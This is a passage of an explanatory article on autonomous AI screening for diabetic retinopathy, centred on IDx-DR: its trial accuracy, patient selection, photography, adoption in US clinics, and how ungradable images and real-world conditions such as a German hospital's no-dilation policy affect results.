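# Autonomous diabetic retinopathy screening and what it shows about full diagnostic autonomy

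## Diabetic eye disease and the idea of a test without a physician reader

Autonomous diabetic retinopathy screening uses software to check people with diabetes for eye damage. A clinic worker photographs the retina, the software analyses the photographs, and the clinic acts on the result without a clinician looking at the images. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the first such system, IDx-DR, in April 2018. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes it as the first autonomous diagnostic AI that the FDA authorised in any field of medicine, and it has been the usual example ever since. Its maker now sells it as LumineticsCore, but the trial and the authorisation use the older name.

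### What diabetes does to the retina

Very small blood vessels feed the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. High blood sugar damages these vessels over the years. As the National Eye Institute's *Diabetic Retinopathy* explains, blood flows through them less easily, some become blocked, and they leak fluid or bleed. The eye then grows new vessels to make up for the blocked ones, but these also leak and bleed easily.

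Doctors can follow this in stages. The first visible signs are microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the vessel walls. Bleeding and patches of poor blood supply come next. Once new vessels appear, doctors call the disease proliferative retinopathy. Blood can then spill into the gel that fills the eye, and scars can pull the retina away from the back of the eye. In diabetic macular edema, fluid from leaking vessels collects in the macula, the central part of the retina that gives sharp vision, and makes it swell. This can happen at any stage, even when the retinopathy is otherwise modest.

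Little of this affects sight at first. Small bulges and bleeds away from the macula do not disturb the part of the retina that people read with. Patients usually notice something only when fluid reaches the macula or blood clouds the gel in front of the retina. Even then, changes in vision are an unreliable warning. SUNY Downstate tells patients they can have both proliferative retinopathy and macular edema and still see well.

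Lundeen, Burke-Conte and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence of Diabetic Retinopathy in the US in 2021*, combined surveys, insurance claims and population studies to estimate that 9.6 million people in the United States had diabetic retinopathy, about 26% of those with diabetes, and that 1.8million, or 5%, had a form that threatened their vision. Retinopathy becomes more common the longer people have diabetes. According to *Diabetes and the Retina*, 21% of Americans who have had diabetes for less than ten years have retinopathy, compared with 76% of those who have had it for more than twenty. Proliferative disease rises over the same span from about 1% to 32%.

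### Why doctors recommend a yearly examination

Looking for diabetic retinopathy before it causes symptoms is worthwhile because treatment works better early. In one large trial of laser treatment for proliferative retinopathy, 15.9% of untreated eyes suffered severe vision loss, compared with 6.4% of treated eyes. Doctors now also inject drugs into the eye to limit the growth of new blood vessels and reduce leakage. The National Eye Institute warns that treatment will not undo damage to vision, but the American Diabetes Association's *Retinopathy, Neuropathy, and Foot Care* (2026), a guideline for clinicians, states that current therapies improve sight for many people. In either case, patients do better if they are treated before their vision is damaged.

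The guideline recommends that people with type 2 diabetes have their first eye examination at diagnosis, because their blood sugar may have been high for years before anyone noticed. People with type 1 diabetes can wait five years, roughly the time retinopathy takes to develop. Examinations are then yearly, though clinicians may extend the interval to two years for patients with normal results and well-managed blood sugar.

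The yearly rule is cautious for patients at low risk. *Screening Intervals for Diabetic Retinopathy and Implications for Care* reports on 3,743 people with type 2 diabetes who had no retinopathy at the start. Only 0.3% developed sight-threatening disease in the first year, rising to 1.8% in the fifth, and the researchers considered a three-year interval safe for this group. In a smaller Icelandic study, researchers examined 296 people without retinopathy every two years. Everyone who developed macular edema or proliferative disease over the following decade had first shown mild retinopathy at an earlier visit. Missing one examination therefore seldom harms a healthy eye much, but missing them year after year, or never having the first one, is dangerous.

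### The ETDRS scale and the line at "more than mild"

Researchers grade retinopathy from photographs on the ETDRS scale, named after the Early Treatment Diabetic Retinopathy Study, a trial of laser treatment. The scale has 15 steps, according to *Current Trends in AI and Eye Disease Diagnostics*; in ordinary practice, doctors more often use a simpler five-step scale. The ETDRS level numbers are labels with gaps between them, so level 40 would not mean twice the damage of level 20. Levels 10 to 20 cover no or mild retinopathy, 35 to 47 moderate retinopathy, and 53 and above anything worse.

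More than mild diabetic retinopathy (mtmDR) means level 35 or higher, or macular edema, in at least one eye. The definition includes macular edema separately because the swelling can occur at any level. Vision-threatening retinopathy is the more severe part of mtmDR, defined as level 53 or higher, or macular edema.

The threshold for mtmDR is level 35 because follow-up care changes there. Under the American Academy of Ophthalmology guideline that Abràmoff and colleagues cite, patients below that level return in a year, patients with moderate retinopathy return sooner, and patients with vision-threatening retinopathy need to see an eye specialist at once. The American Diabetes Association also calls for prompt referral of patients with moderate or worse retinopathy. A test for mtmDR therefore identifies patients who need referral, and a person who tests negative may still have retinopathy.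 The CDC's *Prevalence of Diabetic Retinopathy (DR)* counts level 14 and above as retinopathy in its examination survey, so national prevalence figures include many people who would correctly test negative for mtmDR.

### How to measure such a test

Researchers measure a test's accuracy by comparing its results with a reference standard, an independent diagnosis that they treat as the truth. In a hypothetical example, a clinic tests 100 patients, of whom 20 have mtmDR by the reference standard.

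| | mtmDR present | mtmDR absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test positive | 18 | 8 | 26 |
| Test negative | 2 | 72 | 74 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease who test positive (18 of 20, or 90%). Specificity is the share of people without the disease who test negative (72 of 80, or 90%). Both figures start from the patient's true condition, but the clinic has only the test result. Two other measures start from that result. Positive predictive value is the share of positive results that are correct (18 of 26, or 69%), and negative predictive value is the share of negative results that are correct (72 of 74, or 97%).

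The predictive values depend on how common the disease is among the people tested. If only 10 of the 100 patients had mtmDR, the same test would find 9 of them and wrongly flag 9 of the other 90. Sensitivity and specificity would still be 90%, but half of the positive results would be wrong. A clinic with healthier patients therefore makes more unnecessary specialist referrals for each case it finds, even with the same software.

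The table also has no row for patients whose photographs the test cannot analyse. Clinics do see such patients, and a study that excludes them before calculating accuracy can make the test look better than it is in practice.

### Two older ways to screen, and where patients drop out

The traditional way to screen for diabetic retinopathy is a dilated examination, in which an ophthalmologist or optometrist widens the pupils with eye drops and looks at the retina directly. In *Delphi Consensus on the Use of Fenofibrate as Systemic Therapy*, about 87% of an expert panel agreed that it remains the gold standard among screening methods. The same visit can also reveal cataract and glaucoma, which are more common in people with diabetes.

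The weakness of yearly eye exams is that many patients do not attend them. Malvina Eydelman, then the FDA's director for ophthalmic devices, said that about half of patients do not see their eye doctor yearly, in a statement quoted in Retinal Physician's *FDA Approves First AI Device to Detect Diabetic Retinopathy*. In *Autonomous artificial intelligence for diabetic eye disease increases access and health equity*, Huang, Channa and colleagues (2024) cite earlier findings of 50–60% attendance among people on Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older Americans, and 30–40% in smaller health systems and low-income city populations. In their own system, Johns Hopkins Medicine, 42.2% of more than 17,000 patients with diabetes had a yearly test in 2019. *Social Determinants of Health and Impact on Screening, Prevalence, and Management* reports rates from 11% to 71% across studies.

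This spread arises partly because the figures cover different groups of patients and partly because they define an examination differently. The NCQA's *Eye Exam for Patients with Diabetes*, a quality measure for health plans, gives 2022 rates of 49% to 52% for commercial plans and for Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes. But an examination that finds no retinopathy satisfies the measure for two years, according to Johns Hopkins Medicine's guidance for clinicians, *EED*. So roughly half of these patients did not meet a standard more lenient than a yearly examination.

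Huang and colleagues list several reasons people with diabetes miss eye exams, including misinformation about why regular testing matters, trouble with scheduling, and anxiety. In a focus group they cite, African American patients named transport, lack of free time and the inconvenience of the exam. Most of these reasons relate to having to attend a second appointment at another office when the patient's eyes feel fine.

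The examination also misses disease in patients who do attend. Abràmoff and colleagues cite three earlier studies in which ophthalmologists who looked into the eye directly reached sensitivities of 33%, 34% and 73% against the ETDRS standard. In the invented clinic above, they would find between about 7 and 15 of the 20 cases. These figures deserve some caution because they vary widely and because Abràmoff founded the company that makes IDx-DR, which gave him an interest in a low standard of comparison. They do suggest that a specialist's direct examination and a reading centre's grading of high-quality photographs are different tests, and that "as good as a doctor" means little unless the doctor and the method are specified.

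In the other established method, a family doctor's practice takes colour photographs of the back of the eye, called fundus photographs, often without drops, and sends them to an ophthalmologist to read. *Update on Diagnosis and Treatment of Diabetic Retinopathy*, a Spanish guideline, describes this arrangement as cost-effective. The American Diabetes Association also accepts it, with a trained eye care professional or a reading-centre technician reading the photographs, and judges that good photographs can reveal most clinically important retinopathy.

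Remote reading spares patients with healthy eyes an extra trip, but it loses some of the others before follow-up. Patients whose photographs are too poor to read or show something abnormal still need an in-person examination. Unless a reader is on hand during the visit, these patients have gone home by the time the result arrives, and someone has to reach them and persuade them to make an appointment. Remote reading also needs enough readers. *Present and future screening programs for diabetic retinopathy* cites a projection of 783 million adults with diabetes worldwide by 2045, and examining each of them every year would produce a very large number of photographs.

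The American Diabetes Association endorses photographic screening but warns that photographs are no substitute for a comprehensive dilated examination, which it recommends at the start and yearly after that. This tension in its advice affects software as much as human readers. In practice, photographs most clearly benefit people who would otherwise have had no examination.

### IDx-DR from camera to result

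IDx-DR keeps the camera in the primary care clinic and replaces the distant reader with software. An operator, usually an existing member of staff, uses a specified camera, the Topcon NW400, to take two photographs of each eye, one centred on the optic disc (where the optic nerve enters the eye) and one on the macula. A program on the clinic's computer sends the four images over the internet to a server, where the software checks their quality and, if they are good enough, looks for mtmDR. The diagnosis took 20 seconds in the trial that led to the authorisation, according to the University of Iowa's *FDA's first clearance of AI for autonomous detection of diabetic retinopathy* (2018). If the output is "mtmDR detected", the clinic should refer the patient to an eye care provider immediately. If it is "mtmDR not detected", the patient should be tested again at an appropriate later date. If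 the images are too poor to analyse, the software gives no result, and the clinic should retest the patient at once or refer them. These instructions come from the FDA's decision summary, which Innolitics' *IDx-DR* page reproduces. The summary describes the detection as automatic, "without physician assistance", and Abràmoff and colleagues define "autonomous" in nearly the same way, as the absence of a human expert reading the retinal images.

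That is a narrow definition, and it leaves people in most of the process. Somebody has to decide which patients to test, seat them at the camera and retake blurred pictures. Under the FDA's warnings for the device, physicians should review the results and advise patients about referral, and an eye specialist has to examine the people whom the software flags. IDx-DR does without the clinician who would use an assistive system's output to make the diagnosis. To find out how much of the whole screening process happens without people, we have to follow one test from the choice of the patient to the specialist visit.

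## How people choose the patients and take the photographs

IDx-DR makes its diagnosis from four retinal photographs. These do not show whether the patient has complained of blurred vision or already sees a retina specialist, so people must first decide whether the test suits the patient. They then have to take photographs that the software can use.

### Who may have the test

The FDA authorised IDx-DR for people aged 22 or over who have diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. The company's application did not draw on clinical data to support use in children. According to Innolitics' summary, the labelling limits the test further to stable patients without visual symptoms. Clinics should not use it to diagnose diabetes or to look for other eye diseases such as glaucoma.

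These limits make clinical sense. Patients with known retinopathy already need follow-up, and a yes-or-no answer about mtmDR would not show whether the disease had got worse. Patients with new floaters or blurred vision need an examination whatever the software finds, and a negative result might lead them to put it off.

Abràmoff and colleagues applied similar limits in the trial that led to the authorisation. They excluded people who reported persistent vision loss, blurred vision or floaters, and people with a known history of macular edema, severe or proliferative retinopathy, radiation damage to the retina or a blocked retinal vein. They also excluded people who had previously had laser treatment, eye injections or retinal surgery, and people with conditions or medicines that make the eyes unusually sensitive to light. The trial's accuracy figures therefore apply to people whose retinas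 were healthy as far as anyone knew, although 16 participants turned out to have proliferative retinopathy, a serious form of the disease.

Partway through the trial, the researchers also began to seek out people with high blood sugar, mainly those with an HbA1c (a measure of average blood sugar over recent months) above 9%, to find enough cases of mtmDR. Of the 819 participants in the main analysis, 319 came in this way. About 32% of those 319 had mtmDR, compared with 19% of the other 500. A clinic that offers the test to every eligible patient should probably expect a rate closer to 19%, and so more false alarms for each case it finds than the trial had.

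### Who in the clinic picks the patients

Clinic routine largely determines which of the patients covered by the authorisation are offered the test. Goldstein, Weitzman and colleagues (2023), in *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI*, followed four American health centres through their first year with IDx-DR. All four authors worked for Digital Diagnostics, which sells the system, so they had a reason to look for success, but they describe the daily work in unusual detail.

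At two of the centres, central teams or specialist diabetes nurses ran reports on the patient records to find eligible people, then telephoned them to book a test. At a third, staff went through the day's appointments at a morning meeting and ordered tests in advance. The smallest centre had no such team, so a medical assistant or nurse checked whether patients were eligible while taking their vital signs. At all four, a clinician who noticed an eligible patient during a visit could also order a test for the end of that visit.

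The number of tests depended heavily on whether someone senior pushed for them. Two centres started without a "clinical champion", a clinician who promoted the test and had some authority over the places that offered it. After they found one, monthly tests rose from 8 to 95 at one centre and from 16 to 79 at the other. There was no comparison group, and other things may have changed at the same time, but the software seems unlikely to explain such large increases. Across all four centres, the monthly total rose from 89 tests in the first month to 174 after a year.

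Programmes in which people read the photographs also have trouble finding patients. *Implementing Clinical Informatics Tools for Primary Care–Based Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* (2022) describes one at the University of California San Diego, which put cameras in three primary care clinics. Some orders never led to a photograph, because the patient declined or ran out of time, or because the clinic was short of staff. Together, the clinics photographed 17 to 46 patients a month, and a staff competition helped raise the number in the spring.

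A search of the records can also miss patients. *Blind spots in telemedicine*, a study of staff in another screening programme, describes a medical assistant who noticed that his list of patients with diabetes was too short. Clinicians had not entered the diagnosis for some patients with consistently high blood sugar. He tried to alert them, but his messages went to their spam filters or got no reply. An automatic reminder based on the same records would have missed the same patients.

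Clinics also add their own conditions. A Stanford programme that uses IDx-DR in seven primary care and diabetes clinics offers it to adults who have no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy and have not had a dilated examination in the past 12 months, according to ConsultantLive. The second condition, which is not in the FDA's authorisation, directs the test to people who have missed their yearly examination. Clinics have their own reason to choose these patients. *A reimbursement framework for artificial intelligence in healthcare* explains that the NCQA reworded its eye-examination measure so that an autonomous test counts towards it. The test improves a clinic's score only if the patient has no examination on record.

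Most of these routines start from a visit the patient was already going to make. For example, when the health system Sutter Health tried out AI-enabled cameras at six sites, it tested patients during scheduled primary care appointments (Robeznieks, 2025, *Sutter Health's use of AI-enabled cameras gets eye-opening results*). This saves patients a second trip, but it doesn't help people who rarely see a primary care doctor.

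### How many patients get the test

The best available count of autonomous tests comes from the numbered codes that American clinics use to bill insurers. Since 2021, code 92229 has covered automated detection of retinopathy. Two older codes, 92227 and 92228, cover photographs that people read remotely. Of these, only 92228 requires interpretation by a physician or another qualified professional, according to Retinal Physician's *Reimbursement for Teleophthalmology for Remote Diabetic Eye Screening*.

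Shah, Sokol and colleagues (2024), in *Use of Artificial Intelligence-Based Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy in the US*, searched for these codes in the records of 62 health care organisations. They also counted codes for ordinary retinal photographs and for optical coherence tomography (OCT), a scan that shows the layers of the retina in cross-section. Modern Retina's *Study examines the use of AI–based detection of diabetic retinopathy* reports that, of about 4.96 million patients with diabetes between 2019 and 2023, 209,673 (4.2%) had at least one of the codes. Only 3,440 had the code for an autonomous test. The researchers put that at 0.09% of patients with diabetes. Dividing by the full 4.96 million gives 0.07%, and the difference may be because the code did not exist in the first two years.

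Some later accounts confuse the two percentages. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Diabetic Retinopathy and Diabetic Macular Edema* gives "fewer than 5%" as the share of patients whom AI screened, which is nearly fifty times too high. The 4.2% covers every kind of retinal imaging in the study, most of which was OCT. It leaves out patients whose eyes were examined without imaging. Eye doctors often examine patients with diabetes this way, and the researchers warn that their imaging rates may be too low as a result.

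A rough estimate from insurance claims agrees well with the figure from Shah and colleagues. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the clinical adoption of medical AI through U.S. insurance claims*, found 15,097 claims for code 92229 between January 2021 and June 2023. Their database mainly covers people under 65 with commercial insurance, and they estimate that it holds around 40% of all American claims. If it held the same share of these tests, the national total would be about 38,000 in two and a half years, equivalent to about 0.1% of the roughly 37 million Americans with diabetes. The true total could differ because older patients and those on public insurance may have the test more or less often.

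Wu and colleagues describe an exponential rise in claims up to mid-2023, but Shah and colleagues found little change in use across 62 health organisations. Use there went from 58 tests per 100,000 patients with diabetes in 2021 to 58.6 in 2023, while remote imaging with human readers nearly tripled. Both findings could be true if the growth came mainly from clinics outside those organisations.

Billing codes also miss tests that clinics did not bill for and all tests before 2021, although IDx-DR had been on the market since 2018. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* cites the manufacturer's figure of more than 1,000 clinics with the system. That figure is hard to compare with a count of patients, because a clinic that tests two people a month counts as much as one that tests a hundred.

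More recent evidence is limited. Manatt's *AI-Enabled Care Is on the Rise for Medicare Beneficiaries* places code 92229 among the five most used AI codes in Medicare between 2018 and 2023. In October 2025 the company's founder, Michael Abràmoff, told a conference that total reimbursement for autonomous retinal examinations had been rising for two years, according to Managed Healthcare Executive's *AI in Ophthalmology* (2025). He did not say how many patients had been tested. In April 2025 Nagy, Westlund and colleagues registered a larger study that will compare office examinations, remote reading and autonomous tests from 2021 to 2024. In their plan, they describe the existing evidence on adoption as limited.

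Money may partly explain the slow start. Medicare paid $45.36 for a test in 2021 and $45.75 in 2023. The payment includes nothing for a physician's work and more for the clinic's expenses than code 92228 does, which fits a test that no physician reads. But it has to cover the camera, the software and the operator's time. Wu and colleagues cite an earlier argument that clinics could lose money on every patient they test.

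### Income and location

Wu and colleagues found signs that medical AI in general reaches wealthy areas first. Of the zip codes with at least one AI claim, 32% had a median household income above $100,000, compared with 17% in a random sample of all medical claims. But these figures combine 16 procedures, including heart and liver scans that usually happen in hospitals, so they cannot show whether retinopathy tests follow the same pattern. The zip codes with the most retinopathy claims were in places as different as Philadelphia, Dayton, New Orleans, Green Bay and Stanford. For AI as a whole, the share of zip codes that were metropolitan was 89%, close to the 87% in the random sample.

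Evidence on retinopathy alone shows the opposite pattern. In the study by Shah and colleagues, almost half of the patients who had the autonomous test were Black, compared with about a quarter of those who had other kinds of imaging. More than 80% lived in the South, compared with 40% of the other group. Because there were only 3,440 patients, a few large health systems could account for much of this pattern.

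Johns Hopkins Medicine put IDx-DR in clinics that served poorer patients. Huang and colleagues report that in 2019 the average household income was $63,400 among patients at the clinics that later got the system and $90,200 at those that did not. Between 2019 and 2021, the share of patients who had a yearly eye test, whether autonomous or with an ophthalmologist, rose from 46.1% to 54.5% at the clinics that got the system and stayed at about 40% at the others. The rise was larger among Black patients, from 45.5% to 57.4%, and among patients on Medicaid, from 30.2% to 43.8%. The share changed little among Asian patients, whose rate was already high, and among patients whose preferred language was not English.

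The study did not assign clinics at random, Abràmoff was a co-author, and 2021 was an unusual year for medical appointments. Even so, the results suggest that the test can reach people whom the older arrangements miss, at least where a health system puts it in the clinics they use.

### Taking the photographs

Once staff have chosen a patient, the operator takes four photographs, each covering 45 degrees of the retina. For the pictures of the macula, the operator aims at the fovea, the small pit at its center where vision is sharpest. The camera can usually photograph the retina through an undilated pupil. Goldstein and colleagues describe it as self-aligning, which means it takes less skill to use than older cameras.

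The trial tested whether ordinary clinic staff could take the photographs. Each of the ten sites picked operators from its own employees, and the operators had to confirm that they had never photographed eyes before. They took a single four-hour course on how to take the pictures, improve any that the software rejected, and submit them. They had to record that they had successfully photographed ten people before the trial began, and they received no further training while it ran. The FDA now requires a training programme for every device of this type.

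The operator submits the four photographs, and the software reports within seconds whether they are good enough. If not, it indicates whether the problem is the area covered or the image quality, and the operator tries again. After three failed attempts, the operator gives the patient dilating drops and waits until the pupils are at least 5 millimetres across or 30 minutes have passed. The operator can then try three more times, and if those attempts also fail, the patient gets no result.

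Abràmoff and colleagues report how many retries patients needed:

| Attempt that succeeded | Pupils | Share of patients |
|---|---|---|
| First | Undilated | 64.7% |
| Second | Undilated | 8.5% |
| Third | Undilated | 3.2% |
| Fourth | Dilated | 19.7% |
| Fifth | Dilated | 3.4% |
| Sixth | Dilated | 0.5% |

The shares add up to 100%, so they evidently cover only the patients who eventually got a result. The last three rows add up to 23.6%, which matches the share who needed drops.

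Dilating drops helped far more than repeated attempts. The first attempt failed for about 35% of these patients, and two more attempts without drops succeeded for only a third of that group. Of those who then had drops, more than 80% succeeded on the next attempt. The second and third attempts without drops may not be worth the time, although each success spares a patient the drops and the wait. Patients with cataract, which clouds the lens in front of the retina, needed more attempts and were more likely to need drops.

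Giving drops only when the undilated photographs are unusable makes the length of a test hard for a busy clinic to predict. KFF Health News quotes a patient in California who used to take a bus to a specialist, have his eyes dilated and wait a week for the result. With AI screening, he said, "it takes minutes." That is probably right for the two-thirds of patients whose first photographs are good enough. Nearly a quarter may have to wait up to half an hour for the drops to work, and staff then have to fit them back in at the camera. Abràmoff and colleagues acknowledge that this could be difficult for some clinics. *Diabetic Retinopathy Telemedicine Outcomes With Artificial Intelligence-Based Image Analysis* covers 1,052 consecutive primary care patients at one institution where staff also gave drops only when they were needed.

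### Would another operator get the same result?

If the result depended on who operated the camera, a careless operator could make an autonomous diagnosis unreliable. The company tested for this in a precision study described in the FDA's decision summary. It brought back 24 people from the trial, 12 with mtmDR and 12 without. Each went through the whole imaging procedure ten times, with three operators, two cameras of the same model, and breaks of at least 15 minutes between sessions.

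This produced 240 sets of photographs. The software rejected five sets, all from one person, and the company left them out. In the remaining 235, the result was the same every time for 23 of the 24 people. The other person tested negative nine times and positive once. The agreement reported in the summary is 99.6%. If the five rejected sets counted as disagreements, it would still be high, at 97.5%.

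The study shows that the result was stable for these people, but not that it was correct, since software that missed the same case ten times in a row would have perfect agreement. The sample was also small, because ten sessions with one person reveal much less about other patients than one session with each of ten people. One of the 24 people had an inconsistent result, and by a standard calculation the true share among similar patients could be anywhere from almost zero to about a fifth. All 24 had already been through the procedure once, so they may have been easier to photograph than newcomers. The three operators also cannot represent the range of skill in hundreds of clinics.

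The company also ran a human factors test, which checks whether the intended users can operate a device properly. In three preliminary phases, it tested and improved the camera, instructions and training with people who had no experience. The trial served as the final test. The target was for newly trained operators to get four usable photographs from at least 80% of the patients who completed the procedure, and they did so for 96%.

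The operators needed the full procedure, including drops to dilate the pupils, to meet the target for the share of patients who get a result. Only 76.4% of the patients who got a result did so with undilated pupils. The target was lenient, because a device could meet it and still leave one patient in five without a result.

The test used research volunteers who had agreed to give up the time, at sites where the company had installed the equipment and an outside contractor monitored the work. It did not measure how well operators photograph patients a year after their course, or what happens when a colleague replaces a trained operator. Goldstein and colleagues found that turnover was a practical concern at their four centres, which gave further training when needed and assigned particular people to the camera to maintain their skills. The test also did not cover the choice of patients, because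 the researchers had screened everyone in the trial against a written list of exclusions. In an ordinary clinic, a medical assistant may do this while also taking the patient's blood pressure.

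## When the software cannot give a result

IDx-DR gives no diagnosis to patients whose photographs fail its quality check on every attempt. This happened to about 4% of patients in the trial that led to its authorisation. At a German hospital that gave no dilating drops and allowed no second attempt, more than a third of patients got no result.

### What the quality check looks for

IDx-DR has one algorithm for image quality and another for diagnosis. Abràmoff and colleagues describe the quality algorithm as several independent detectors. One checks that the photographs cover the right area of the retina, and the others check focus, colour balance and exposure. A fault in any of these can hide disease. If the camera points too far to one side, a bleed may lie outside the picture. Blur can hide a microaneurysm, which is only a tiny dot, and a photograph that is much too dark or too bright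 has little detail to analyse.

The algorithm assesses the four photographs together. Its message to the operator distinguishes problems with the area photographed from problems with image quality, but does not give the cause of poor quality. A cataract or a badly focused camera can blur a photograph, and the operator can correct only the focus.

Small pupils cause many of these failures. The camera lights and photographs the retina through the pupil, so a narrow pupil tends to give a dark or patchy picture. The flash then makes the pupil shrink further. For this reason, Krogh, Ørskov and colleagues (2026), in *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care*, had staff at Danish general practices wait at least 20 seconds between photographs. Older patients are harder to photograph because pupils narrow and lenses become cloudier with age.

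When a person reads photographs remotely, they notice if one is unusable. Nobody reads the photographs in an autonomous test, so the quality algorithm has to detect the unusable ones.

### Imageability

Imageability is the share of patients for whom the system returns a disease result. To calculate it, researchers must decide which patients to include in the denominator, and the trial allows more than one choice.

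In the trial, 892 people completed all the procedures. The software gave no result for 33 of them. Another 40 had no completed grading from the reading centre, the group of expert graders in Wisconsin who supplied the reference standard. That left 819 people with both a result and a reference grade. Abràmoff and colleagues define imageability as the share of people with a reference grade for whom the software gave a result, which was 819 of 852, or 96.1%. They also report that 819 of the 892, or 92%, were fully analysable.

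A clinic would want to know how many of its patients will get a result. The 96.1% leaves out the 40 people whose professional photographs the reading centre could not grade, some of whom probably had eyes that anyone would find hard to photograph. The 92% counts these people as failures even if IDx-DR gave them a result. Most of them probably did get one, because Abràmoff and colleagues ran a worst-case calculation that gave each of the 40 the opposite grade to the software's result. If all 40 had a result, the clinic's figure would be 859/892, or 96.3%. So 96% seems about right for the trial, and 92% too pessimistic.

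The FDA's decision summary, which Innolitics reproduces, gives the number of patients without a result as 33 in one place, as the paper does, and as 38 out of 857 people with a reference grade in another. The total of 73 people who could not be analysed is the same either way, so the difference seems to come from five people whom the company counted sometimes as lacking a reference grade and sometimes as lacking a software result. With 38 failures, imageability would be 819/857, or 95.6%. The summary prints 96.1%, but its margin of error, 94.0% to 96.8%, fits the lower figure. Five people make little difference to imageability, and the paper's counts are more consistent than the summary's.

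### How patients without a result change the accuracy

Of the 33 people without a result, 10 had mtmDR by the reference standard. The trial's main accuracy figures leave all 33 out. Including them changes sensitivity and specificity in ways that depend on what the clinic does next:

| Patients without a result | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 173/198 = 87.4% | 556/621 = 89.5% |
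| Sent home as if negative | 173/208 = 83.2% | 579/644 = 89.9% |
| Referred as if positive | 183/208 = 88.0% | 556/644 = 86.3% |

If a clinic using the same software sends these patients home, it misses 10 more people with the disease, and sensitivity falls below the 85% performance threshold that the company and the FDA had set. If it refers them all, it catches those 10 but also refers 23 people who do not have mtmDR.

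The FDA's labelling requires the safer course, and warns that a patient who still has no result after dilating drops may have vision-threatening retinopathy or another problem such as cataract. The trial gives this warning some support, since about 30% of the people without a result had mtmDR, compared with about 24% of those with one. But only 33 people had no result, so the true share could be anywhere from about a sixth to almost half, and the trial cannot show that a failed test is a sign of disease. It does show that a failed test is not reassuring in the way a negative result is, since only about 4% of patients who tested negative had mtmDR.

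The same problem affected studies of human readers long before IDx-DR. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of diagnostic accuracy* (Piyasena, Murthy and colleagues, 2018) covered 26 studies in which people graded digital photographs of the retina. In 13 of them, the researchers dropped ungradable images from the analysis. In six others, they counted these images as positive tests, which can make a programme look more accurate than its graders are. One of those studies reported a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 100%. When Piyasena and colleagues recalculated without the ungradable images, both fell to about 86%.

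In the review, an average of 18.4% of images were ungradable without dilating drops and 6.2% with them. Among gradable images, pooled sensitivity was 86% with or without drops. Drops therefore seem to help mainly by making more images gradable. However, in the few studies that photographed the same people before and after dilation, sensitivity was 82% without drops and 88% with them.

### Who was left without a usable result in the trial

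Abràmoff and colleagues compare the 819 people they could analyse with the 73 they could not:

| Characteristic | Analysed (819) | Not analysed (73) |
|---|---|---|
| Lens opacities, or a lens that could not be graded | 10.4% | 47.9% |
| Aged 65 or over | 30.9% | 47.9% |
| Black | 28.2% | 46.6% |
| White | 63.9% | 46.6% |

Cloudy lenses made by far the largest difference to whether the software could give a result. It gave no result for 35 (29%) of the 120 people with lens opacities or a lens that could not be graded, compared with 38 (5%) of the other 772. It also gave no result for 34 (13%) of the 265 Black participants, about twice the rate among white participants (6%).

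According to Abràmoff and colleagues, the groups differed significantly only in lens status, not in race, ethnicity, mean age or HbA1c. The result for race probably depends on how the categories are compared. The trial recorded nine racial categories, several with only a few people, and a test across many small categories can easily miss a difference between two large ones. Comparing Black participants with everyone else gives a gap that chance alone would produce only about once in a thousand trials. This comparison was chosen after seeing the data, so it deserves less weight than a planned one, but the gap seems too large to dismiss.

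The cause of this difference is less clear. The 73 include the 40 people who had no reference grade, so the difference may have arisen at the reading centre as much as in IDx-DR's quality check. Black participants may also have been older or had more cataracts. Either way, people with cloudy lenses and Black participants were underrepresented in the accuracy figures relative to their share of the trial.

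### A German hospital without drops or retakes

The most detailed account of failed tests outside the trial comes from a specialist diabetes hospital in Karlsburg, north-eastern Germany, where an ophthalmologist is available only once a week. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* (Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on 875 inpatients there between February 2020 and November 2021. Staff could not take a full set of photographs for 92 of them (10.5%), and the software rejected the photographs of another 228 (26.1%). The remaining 555 patients (63.4%) got a result.

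The hospital used the system under harsher conditions than the American authorisation allows for:

- Nobody received dilating drops. The researchers wanted a test that could run without an ophthalmologist nearby, and drops can occasionally bring on acute glaucoma, a sudden rise in eye pressure. They acknowledge that this is rare and cite a Dutch study in which it happened to two of 6,760 people.
- Staff could not retake photographs after the software had rejected them. The researchers chose this rule to imitate a busy clinic and to compare the operators fairly.
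- The study excluded nobody with diabetes who agreed to take part. It included children, people with known retinopathy and people who had already had laser treatment or eye injections.
- Staff photographed some patients with a Zeiss camera, although the American authorisation covers only the Topcon NW400. They failed to get a full set from 40% of the 47 patients for whom they used the Zeiss.

The first two conditions may explain most of the difference from the trial. In the trial, the first attempt without drops succeeded for about 62% of the 852 patients in the imageability calculation, close to the 63.4% at Karlsburg. Two more attempts without drops raised the trial's figure to about 73%, and drops raised it to 96%. The patients were different, so the close match is partly luck. Still, it suggests that the trial's 96% depended on both the repeat attempts and the drops, and that a clinic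 that skips the drops to save time would have far more failures.

### Pupils, age and cataract

Hunfeld and colleagues measured the pupils of 141 patients. The average was 4.28 millimetres among those who got a result, 3.49 among those whose photographs the software rejected, and 2.65 among those from whom staff could not get a full set of photographs. Only 32% of patients with pupils under 3 millimetres got a result. When operators in the American trial used drops, they aimed for pupils of at least 5 millimetres.

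Age followed the same pattern. Patients with a result were 46 years old on average, those with rejected photographs 61, and those without a full set 64. Cataract mattered too, as in the trial. The software rejected the photographs of about 60% of patients whose records mentioned a cataract obscuring the view of the retina, although there were only about 20 such patients. Patients without a result also had slightly worse eyesight.

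Some of the patients most in need of a specialist were the hardest to photograph. Staff could not get a full set of photographs from half of the 16 patients with known macular edema in the left eye, or from 37% of the 63 with severe retinopathy in that eye, compared with 10.5% of all patients. The problem would affect fewer patients in an American clinic that follows the labelling and does not test people with known retinopathy.

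These factors overlap, but Hunfeld and colleagues analysed them one at a time. An older patient is more likely to have small pupils, a cataract and advanced retinopathy all at once. The study therefore shows which patients the software is more likely to fail on, but not how much each factor contributes. Small pupils are the easiest of these problems to fix if the clinic has dilating drops.

### Differences between operators

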